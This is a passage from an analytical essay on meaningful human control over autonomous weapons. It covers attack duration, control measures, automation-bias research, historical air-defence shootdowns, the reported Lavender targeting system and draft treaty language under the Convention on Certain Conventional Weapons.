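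In the weekend sweep, if an attack starts at detection, the weapons begin a new one at every launcher they find, and Roff and Moyes's rule would require a separate human order for each. If an attack starts at activation, the whole weekend could count as one attack, and the commander would have to answer at the outset for everything that followed. Activation seems the better choice because it places the duty on a person while that person can still act on it. But it sets no upper limit on the length of an attack. That limit has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from how far ahead, and over how wide an area, the commander can foresee what the weapon will do.

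### How "timely" can mean picoseconds or days

Roff and Moyes allow a range of picoseconds to days for a "timely" intervention. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, which looks absurdly short for a human to exercise control.

An intervention is timely if there is enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do, send the command and have the machine respond before the harm becomes unavoidable. If a navy can switch off its mines remotely and a civilian convoy is due in three days, a decision tomorrow is timely. When a car needs its driver to take over, the driver has only seconds. Defensive software inside a computer network may have to stop a faulty response before a person could notice it.

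The distance at which a moving weapon selects its target determines how long its supervisor has to intervene. A munition flying at 180 km/h covers 50 metres every second, so if it selects a truck from 500 metres away, it reaches it in ten seconds. If the picture takes two seconds to arrive and the order to abort takes two seconds to get back, the supervisor has six seconds to see that the truck is actually a school bus and press the button. This calculation doesn't account for how well people perform under that kind of pressure.

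At the shortest timescales no human can intervene, so Roff and Moyes sensibly do not insist on a human interrupter. But an automatic cut-out is part of the machine, and where it is the only way to stop the weapon, the human contribution is deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. That decision must be made before the information behind it goes out of date. An officer who activates a very fast weapon based on yesterday's photographs has acted too late.

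### Three kinds of control

The study by Boulanin and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts disagreed about how much control users would need in the long run. Some expected better technology to overcome the legal difficulties, so that users would need less control during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to judge each situation in context, however good the machines become. Both groups agreed that users should, at a minimum, exercise three kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over its environment and through human–machine interaction. These three kinds of control affect strike area and delay in quite different ways.

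The user can directly reduce the gaps in distance and time by controlling the weapon's parameters. Software can limit the area and the running time, as can cruder means such as fixing the weapon in one place or switching it off remotely after a set period. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves the permitted area or malfunctions. The user should also know how many munitions it can release and how wide an area each one damages, because a weapon that stays inside its boundary can still scatter fragments beyond it.

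Restricting the type of target reduces the number of things the weapon could wrongly attack, without changing the area or the delay. A judgement that a target is lawful can also stay valid for longer. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature and will probably still be so when the weapon finds it, but a house is a lawful target only while enemy forces are using it, so a judgement about it may be wrong a few hours later.

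Controls on the environment are meant to keep the situation from changing during the delay, not to shorten it. At sea and in the air, a force can declare and enforce an exclusion zone and warn off civilian ships and aircraft by radio. On land, it can put up fences and signs. Armies fenced and marked minefields to keep civilians out, but this did not protect them well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Reliably excluding civilians from a populated area is very hard, and a commander who has put up warnings still has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

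Human–machine interaction means letting someone supervise the weapon and step in, which shortens the delay between the last human decision and the strike. If a supervisor can see what is happening and abort, the last human decision moves from the launch to the latest moment at which the supervisor could have stopped the weapon but let it continue. The study suggests that a weapon may need less supervision while travelling to its target area than when it is armed and searching.

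Once an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can intervene, and the longer the weapon keeps flying, the more time has passed since the last effective decision. The study therefore advises users to plan for losing the link and to rely more on limits that work without it, such as narrow target types and fail-safes. According to the study, most loitering munitions in 2020 were still intended to operate under human supervision. The drones that Russian operators sent towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no radio link.

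Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of control in most circumstances, and where one is weak, the others must be stronger. They say a weapon that targets people probably always needs a supervisor, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. A weapon that targets only objects might do without one in a few narrow settings, if the limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that nobody else is at risk.

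### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how quickly strike area and delay erode what an operator knows. They do not describe any real weapon. Imagine a loitering munition that flies at 180 km/h and scans a strip of ground 2 km wide. If it never covers the same ground twice, then:

area searched = speed × time × sensor width

With a time limit of six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, the munition searches 180 × 0.1 × 2 = 36 square kilometres. With a limit of nine hours, it searches 3,240.

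Suppose that every 1,000 square kilometres contain, on average, one civilian object that the software would mistake for a target. The expected number of these false matches is 0.036 in the short search and 3.24 in the long one. If they are scattered randomly and independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number and e is about 2.718.

The situation also changes while the munition flies. Suppose civilians the commander did not foresee arrive at the place that matters once every two hours on average, again at random. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is e^(−t/2).

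| | Six minutes | Nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 36 square km | 3,240 square km |
| Expected false matches | 0.036 | 3.24 |
| Chance of meeting at least one | About 3.5% | About 96% |
| Chance that no unforeseen civilian has arrived | About 95% | About 1% |

The two columns have the same weapon, software and commander, and differ only in the time limit. The commander's picture of the area is probably still right after six minutes, but after nine hours it is almost certainly wrong in some important way.

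The same calculation can be applied to the controls. If the nine-hour munition is confined to a box of 36 square kilometres, the chance that the box contained a false match at the start falls back to 3.5%, but the chance that a civilian has arrived in the meantime remains about 99%. A sea mine is in roughly this position, since it covers a very small area for a very long time. If the target profile is instead made a hundred times more selective, so that there is one false match per 100,000 square kilometres, the nine-hour search has about a 3% chance of meeting one, but the chance of an arrival again stays the same. To deal with arrivals, somebody has to shorten the flight, keep civilians away or check the area again. A supervisor who checked a live picture every six minutes would never rely on information more than six minutes old, provided that the picture showed the newcomers and the supervisor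 acted on it.

The calculation depends on assumptions that would not hold in real conditions. Munitions circle and cross their own path, which reduces the area they cover but gives the software several chances to misread the same object. Civilians arrive together, in columns of refugees or when a market opens, rather than independently at a steady rate. The calculation also treats the speed, the sensor and the rate of false matches as constant, but weather and light would change all of them.

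The calculation also omits a lot. An encounter with a false match may not lead to an attack, because a single-use munition might find a real target first. The calculation doesn't include how many people a strike would harm or what it would achieve, so it can't be used to judge whether an attack is proportionate. It leaves out decoys and inaccuracy. The drone at Zaporizhzhia missed, and a small strike area on the map did not protect the people in the building it hit.

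### Orders given in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to hold a person responsible even when there is a long delay between their decision and the system's action. Devitt points out that having a human watch in real time sometimes helps little. Software that answers a cyberattack acts faster than anyone can follow, and an uncrewed vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots does so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. In both cases, she would have the commander think through the decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive".

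Devitt thinks a commander could authorise a machine's later actions in a way modelled on advance care directives in medicine. Patients began to write these in the 1970s, and could use them to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later became unable to decide. A patient who has time to think and access to good advice settles what others may do when the patient can't take part.

Preparing the directive matters more than signing it. The commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down fast operations until a person could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones to bring the important moments closer together. The directive would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the acceptable risks, who is responsible for which functions, and what records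 the system must keep. If the commander received only part of the relevant information, the directive would lose much of its force, just as a patient's consent does when the patient is only partly informed.

This would be a clear improvement on an officer who switches on a weapon out of habit. It gives investigators something to examine afterwards and makes people ask awkward questions before the weapon leaves the ship. It also suits very fast weapons. If a crew confirms the directive for its defensive gun two minutes before a missile arrives, the human decision is recent, even though nobody could have made it during the attack.

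It works less well for slow operations, which Devitt also has in mind. One of her less controversial examples is a set of rules for smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, which could specify the sound of the ship's engines, an area of sea and the conditions for abandoning the attack. If the run takes ten minutes and nothing else in those waters sounds similar, such rules are a good way to control a single attack. But if the torpedo waits for three weeks, the ship may by then have surrendered, or picked up survivors from another wreck. The rules cover these possibilities only if somebody thought of them and the torpedo's sensors can detect them.

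Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that the earlier conversations did not cover. She notes that plans can fail in war too, as at the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led the British to disaster. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what the commander authorised. That is true, but the same reliability is a danger when circumstances change. A doctor can at least see that the patient now has a condition the directive did not cover, while a torpedo that never departs from its orders will carry them out even after they have stopped making sense.

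Devitt offers a method but sets no limits of her own. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive that explains why. Her list of the directive's contents has no separate entry for an expiry time, though the authorised limits of the mission could include one. An expiry time should probably be compulsory. Someone should also have to confirm at launch that the directive's assumptions still hold, so that the delay is measured from that check rather than from a signature months earlier.

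With those additions, an advance order is compatible with Roff and Moyes's rule as long as it covers one attack. A standing order that lets a fleet strike any matching target for the rest of the season still stretches the idea of a single attack too far, even if it is better documented.

### Sea, desert and city

The objection to a simple limit on delay, such as a thirty-minute maximum for every autonomous weapon, is that no single number could suit open sea, empty desert and a crowded city. Boulanin and colleagues tested a similar idea with invented but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no one combination of controls is likely to fit every situation.

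Suppose a commander will accept at most a 5% chance that the illustrative munition meets a false match. If there is one false match per 1,000 square kilometres, the munition may search for about eight and a half minutes. It may search for about 14 hours in a desert with one per 100,000 square kilometres, but for only about half a second in a city with one per square kilometre. A thirty-minute limit would therefore be needlessly short in the desert and dangerously long in the city.

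So the objection rules out a single number of minutes for every place. It doesn't show that limits are arbitrary, because the same tolerance for error produced all three results. The results differ because the places do, and even "sea" or "desert" is too coarse a label. A busy strait can resemble the city, and a desert road may fill with refugees. Boulanin and colleagues would ask how predictable the particular environment is, how well the user can observe it and keep civilians out, and how an enemy might interfere.

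Fixed numbers still have advantages. Commanders in wartime will rarely know the density of false matches, and one who wants to launch can guess low. The 5% is also a moral choice that cannot be derived from a formula. A timer is cruder, but a tired officer can understand it, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the unit set it. The draft treaty text that states are discussing includes limits on duration and area. A reasonable compromise would be to set a maximum for each type of weapon and require a shorter limit wherever the surroundings call for it. In the city, half a second is too short for a search, so a person would have to pick out the target first, as the crew of a remotely piloted drone already does.

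## Judging whether the operator really decides

Having a person select each target is a safeguard only if that person really makes the decision. Article 36's imaginary operator, who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, plainly doesn't. Most real operators are harder to judge because they may have a screen full of data, orders to check it and a working abort button, and still approve nearly everything the computer proposes.

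Whether the operator really decides depends partly on what the operator knows. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, want operators to understand the situation around the target, how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong. The operator needs enough time to use this knowledge and must also be able to refuse, which an abort button does little to ensure if pressing it could end the operator's career.

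The rate at which operators refuse the software's proposals is easy to measure, but it means little unless somebody knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and the reviewers reject ten. If 100 of the targets were mistakes, at least 90 mistakes got through, however careful the reviewers felt they were. But if only five were mistakes, ten rejections would be no cause for alarm. An army could test its reviewers more directly by adding known mistakes to the list during exercises and counting how many they catch.

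### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
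5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal. He would accept level 2 if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate about each option, though he worries that people will simply take the top item on a ranked list. He rejects the other three.

His reasons come mostly from psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow, deliberate and easily disrupted by stress or hurry. When they reason automatically, they suppress doubt and invent stories to connect whatever is in view, so farm workers loading rakes onto a truck can look like fighters loading rifles. They also ignore evidence they haven't seen, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile until they notice the wolf attacking his goats. And they tend to accept suggestions, which leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without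 checking it enough.

Another problem with level 4 is that the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Sharkey argues that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, because an operator who hesitates out of doubt has in effect agreed to the strike.

He argues against level 3 by citing an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that asking people to approve a single answer can make them check it less carefully, but weaker evidence for ruling out level 3 everywhere, because it comes from one interface and one kind of task. The line between levels 2 and 3 is also rather fine, since a level 2 reviewer who always takes the first item on the list is in practice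 working at level 3.

### A strict default with exceptions

Sharkey's verdicts, applied strictly, would outlaw even the automatic mode of a ship's defensive gun. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, keep his scale almost unchanged but make levels 1 and 2 the default. Less human control is acceptable only where states have agreed on an exception for a particular type of weapon and a particular use, so whoever wants an exception has to justify it.

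They judge exceptions by three purposes that human control must serve: catching a weapon's failures before they harm civilians, ensuring that somebody can answer for a breach of the law, and leaving decisions about people's lives to a moral agent, which a machine is not.

Each exception is an if-then rule that sets the level of control according to what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. For a fixed military target that planners chose in advance, level 3 may be enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Level 3 is also their minimum for attacking people or crewed vehicles on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, since someone must still check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. They allow level 4 only for purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx or the Israeli Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. If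 a weapon loiters, learns from data or works in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict and the case for levels 1 and 2 is stronger.

Level 5 fails unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the human really chooses the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate this with missiles that need no guidance after launch. If a person fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, the person has chosen the targets, even though the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves. If the person only draws a box on a map and the missile searches it, as the British Brimstone can, the missile chooses the target. An early Brimstone that worked only this way did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

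The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but its exception for defensive systems needs careful drafting. Such an exception would have covered the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 unless the "where" part excluded airspace crowded with friendly planes. Amoroso and Tamburrini list friendly forces among the things this part should consider, so their rule can exclude such cases, but only if the people who draft each exception take those forces into account.

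### Air defence crews and their accidents

Bode and Watts examined the Patriot shootdowns and other accidents in 2021, alongside a catalogue of automated features in 28 air defence systems. They conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has in some situations become "meaningless", because the systems are too fast and complex for crews to really deliberate, and because decades of software upgrades have gradually left crews with less to do. In automatic mode, several of the close-range systems reportedly take only about six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts also argue that states have come to treat this small human role as normal without ever debating it.

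| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | Time to decide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis system on USS Vincennes | 290 | About four minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 | About one minute for the Tornado | The software mistook the Tornado for a missile |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | The launcher was probably working alone, without civilian air traffic data |
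| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds | The crew expected cruise missiles and couldn't reach its commanders |

The Patriot case fits their argument best. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also worked badly. The British inquiry reported that the army trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, and the army had cut back on training because it was so confident in the automatic mode. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign hit friendly aircraft.

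Sharkey presents the shootdowns as a failure of the quick veto, which is level 4. But in the British account, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, which sounds more like level 3. The distinction hardly matters here, because the crew had about a minute, a wrong classification on the screen and no good way to check it.

Since 1987, American law has barred missile defences such as the Patriot from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, says that little more than a "warm body" at the control station meets the requirement. After the shootdowns, crews had to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. This restored a real human check, but Hawley says it "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for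 crews to ask permission.

The Vincennes fits less well. Its Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. More trust in the system's altitude reading might have saved the 290 people killed when the Vincennes shot the airliner down. The way Aegis displayed information was partly at fault. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a navy plane landing on a carrier, and the captain didn't know. The crew was also exchanging fire with Iranian boats. But a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held his fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

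In the two most recent cases, outsiders don't know how much the system did by itself. Iran's claim that the crew mistook the Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile suggests that people were running the Tor manually, since airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. Bode and Watts argue that even then "human error" is too easy a verdict, because it blames the lowest person in the chain for a system that gave them ten seconds to decide and didn't show them the surrounding air traffic.

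That reply is fair, and their evidence that crews often lack time and information is strong. They have much less evidence that automation caused the problem, since only the Patriot case clearly involves automation. They also studied accidents, so they can't tell how often a crew noticed a mistake and held fire.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can include a comparison group, which accident reports lack. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task, then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having had more or less testing and training. A control group got no advice.

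Comparing answers before and after the advice shows how much the advice influenced each person. Including a human analyst lets researchers distinguish trust in machines from a general willingness to listen to advisers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. If it holds for soldiers, a half-day introduction to a new targeting system could make operators worse at checking it.

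*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group judged more accurately when to trust AI and was less prone to automation bias. The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they conclude that training in decision-making, and specifically in AI, can reduce the risk.

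This is encouraging evidence against the idea that anyone shown a recommendation will simply accept it. But the participants were not under fire, and the content of the training matters. The Patriot crews were trained to trust their system. The researchers also point out that senior officers may make an organisation rely too much on AI even if no individual operator is biased, and they suggest testing this on teams in a laboratory.

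### When the software only recommends

The most prominent allegation of this kind concerns Israel's targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation, citing anonymous intelligence officers, into Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Decision-support systems like this leave the decision to a person, so they are nominally at level 2 or 3. One source said that reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The investigation also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

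The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts conflict on the facts that would show whether the reviewers had control. Anonymous insiders can be mistaken or have grievances, and an army accused of war crimes has a strong motive to describe its rules rather than its practice. Records of how long each review took, and how many names the reviewers rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

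If the sources are right, the reviewers didn't have meaningful control. Checking only whether the target is male removes women the system marked by mistake but none of the men. If 10% of 1,000 names were wrong, nearly all of the roughly 100 mistakes could remain on the list. The quick check is tempting because one reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name can get through all 1,000 in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

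An earlier investigation by the same outlets, in 2023, suggests what caused the hurry. One source said automation had raised the number of new targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call this an induced shortage of time, because commanders created it and could have chosen a slower pace.

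They also explain why a reviewer might not refuse even with enough time. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the software. The list also makes it easier to agree, because the names are already on the screen and reasons to doubt them take effort to find.

Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example of a shortage of time that nobody chose, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters hope that AI will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because even a very accurate system could report an attack that isn't happening, and people would need time to check. If software gives the warning two minutes earlier but checking takes three minutes longer, leaders have one minute less to decide. AI may still help, but a faster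 warning doesn't help much if people can't verify it quickly.

### Extending control to advice

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the requirement should cover advice from software as well as weapons, and they call this "extended" meaningful human control. The person deciding must be able to check whether the software's detections are correct, judge its recommendation carefully, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject bad advice.

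They propose three ways to make this possible. Designers should present results in a form people can interpret, and slow the process down where the stakes are high. Commanders should specify who is responsible for what, from the software's design to its use. Training should teach scepticism as well as how to operate the system. It should also correct the habit of accepting advice only when it confirms what the reviewer already believed, a habit that a high refusal rate could easily hide.

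These three measures are the right response to the Lavender allegations because they address the conditions of the decision rather than who signs it. It is less clear how to check whether an army has complied. Amoroso and colleagues set no minimum time for a review and give no way to measure scepticism, so a commander who wants more targets could adopt all three measures and still reward the fastest reviewers. Testing reviewers with planted mistakes would help, as would a ban on judging them by how many targets they approve. The same problem arises when civilian officials approve a computer's decisions about people.

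### Certification instead of control

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that such systems shut out moral judgement, because their speed and technical presentation lead the operator to process data rather than ask whether the killing is right. On this view, a well-designed screen and an extra ten minutes may not help much, because the software has already turned a person into a target to confirm.

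Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot whose Tomahawk experiment Sharkey relies on, also doubts that people can exercise much control under pressure. Unlike Sharkey, she argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the demand for meaningful human control may be a red herring. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and stress and hurry lead people to overlook information. She would instead require two certifications. People would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and the weapon would be certified through rigorous tests proving that it does better than a human in similar circumstances.

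She supports this with two military accidents. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know that. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

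In May 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process didn't catch the mistake.

The Black Hawk case is a problem for the view that a human decision is enough. Pilots at the scene, not software, chose the helicopters as targets. Sharkey could answer that this was never level 1 control, because the pilots lacked the awareness and the time to deliberate that he requires. That is true, but combat pilots will seldom meet that standard. Cummings's case for machines is also weak here. In 2019 she thought computer vision was far too unreliable for moving targets, since software that recognised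 a school bus in a normal position could fail when the bus lay on its side. Her assessment is now seven years old, but by her own standard nobody could have certified a machine to do the pilots' job when she wrote.

The embassy bombing supports Cummings less than it first appears to. It shows that people can get a target wrong even when it cannot move and nobody is rushing. But the bomb hit the building the crew aimed it at, and a perfectly certified weapon would have done the same. A reviewer with an accurate map and the authority to stop the strike might have prevented the deaths, which is very close to what supporters of meaningful human control ask for. Cummings herself says that the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions, so her position on fixed targets is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's.

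Certification also depends on tests that Cummings concedes engineers did not yet know how to run. They can't tell from a high average score which cases the software will get wrong, and some of its mistakes may be ones that any person would notice. The Patriot is also a discouraging precedent, because its trouble recognising friendly aircraft had shown up in many training exercises before 2003 and the army used it anyway. Certification protects people only if officials are willing to withhold it, and they face pressures of their own. Her proposal to end the American policy that shields weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents would at least change the industry's incentives.

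Schwarz also claims more than the evidence supports. In the Lavender allegations, much of the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets, and they could have allowed more time with the same software. The 2026 experiment suggests that trained people can remain somewhat critical of a machine's advice. But she identifies something that certification would miss. Testing whether a weapon finds the right target and follows the rules doesn't establish whether an attack is worth the deaths it would cause.

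A certificate also doesn't limit how often an army uses the system, so Russell's objection to the argument from accuracy applies here too. One source described a jump in Gaza from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. After such a jump, software with half the error rate of human analysts would still propose about 365 times as many mistaken targets as they did.

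## Writing the requirement into international law

An army that sets its own review times and target quotas also decides how much human control to keep. International law is the obvious way to hold every army to the same standard. States have been working on this slowly since 2013, when, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule that all the others want.

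How much a new treaty would add depends on what the existing law already requires.

### What Article 57 requires

The best basis for human control in existing law is Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Moyes used its wording to argue that the law binds people rather than machines. The article also sets out what those people must do.

Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is military, and not to go ahead if they expect excessive civilian harm. At the expert group's last session, the British delegate stressed that this calls for judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Somebody has to make those judgements. If a weapon is too unpredictable for its commander to make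 them, the commander can't comply with Article 57, and using the weapon is unlawful even if it hits a military target.

Once an attack has begun, the people in charge must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Together, these duties could imply that somebody has to watch every autonomous weapon until it strikes, because a commander with no information about the target area could not notice either problem.

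That goes too far, because armies have always fired shells that nobody can recall, and Article 57 doesn't ban artillery. Singapore's delegate added that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. But the duty of constant care does count against weapons that search for a long time, because they leave time for precautions that a shell landing after forty seconds does not. An army that could fit a radio link or a short timer but sends a munition out for nine hours with neither has probably skipped a feasible precaution.

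The Red Cross told the same session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The Red Cross regards this requirement as a consequence of existing rules. This seems the best reading of Article 57, because it explains why an ordinary shell needs no radio link and why a nine-hour search over a town would probably be illegal.

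Russia also accepts that human control is important for complying with the law. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia's position is that each state should decide what form human control takes. The American delegate at that meeting wanted more work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology.

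The main dispute is over who decides how much control a given weapon needs. Austria's delegate feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Suppose one army lets a munition search for at most six minutes, another lets the same munition search for nine hours, and both claim to comply with Article 57. Without a more specific rule, it would be hard to show that the second army had done anything wrong until one of its munitions hit civilians, and perhaps not even then. This is a good reason to want a treaty even if existing law already requires human control.

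Another reason is that some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the first Additional Protocol. Many lawyers consider the core of Article 57 to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. But Türkiye explicitly denied that it was acknowledging any settled customary rules by accepting the expert group's text. The argument from Article 57 is therefore stronger when applied to Britain, which is a party, than to Türkiye.

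### Rival wordings

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013, but the US Defense Department prefers a different phrase. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

An officer can exercise judgement without having much control, for example by studying the maps and weighing the risks before launching a weapon that the officer then cannot influence for nine hours. "Appropriate" is also at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful", and under the directive the department itself decides what is appropriate. The American phrase does have the advantage of fitting very fast defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun, without a special exception.

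By 2025 the expert group was working with a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both nouns and allows the right level to vary with context. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes delegates still debating what the term meant.

In the last session the chair reversed the order of the phrase, making it "control and human judgment". Several delegations cared a great deal about this change. Israel's delegate said that the old wording made it easy to read the phrase as human control over the weapon while it operates. Israel also wanted to count the judgment people exercise earlier, when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and activate it. The British delegate supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs.

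Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. In the new phrase, "human" modifies only "judgement", so a timer or an electronic boundary could count as control. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

Roff and Moyes might not object, since they allow an automatic process to interrupt a weapon. But the new wording makes it easier to argue that one human decision at the start is always enough if the machine then keeps to its settings. Another part of the same paragraph lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh's delegate saw the same danger there and warned that human involvement could become remote or merely procedural.

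None of these phrases can tell an officer whether a particular weapon is acceptable. That depends on the specific measures that accompany them.

### The draft of 18 December 2025

In 2023 the Convention's parties asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. One version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from 18 December 2025 (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It was provisional, and according to a note at the top, nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

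The draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. Its two tiers of rules prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons

- that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war;
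- whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances;
- against civilians or civilian objects.

States would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them when no longer needed.

Most of this repeats rules that apply to every weapon. The second prohibition comes closest to the 2015 open letter's call for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. But it depends on the circumstances of use, so it might prohibit a munition over a town and allow the same munition over open sea. It also makes no exception for defensive weapons. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want an explicit ban on weapons that target people, which the draft lacks.

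The restrictions are more specific. States should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, including by learning during the mission. It should have a way to be switched off in time, or to destroy or disable itself. Users should confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on soldiers, but such a major restriction would surely need plainer wording.

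The draft would have states limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own, so that its effects stay foreseeable. The limits on duration and area are sensible because long searches over wide areas quickly make a commander's information useless. The number of engagements matters separately, because one order to release forty munitions into ten square kilometres for half an hour could lead to forty strikes, even though the area and time are modest.

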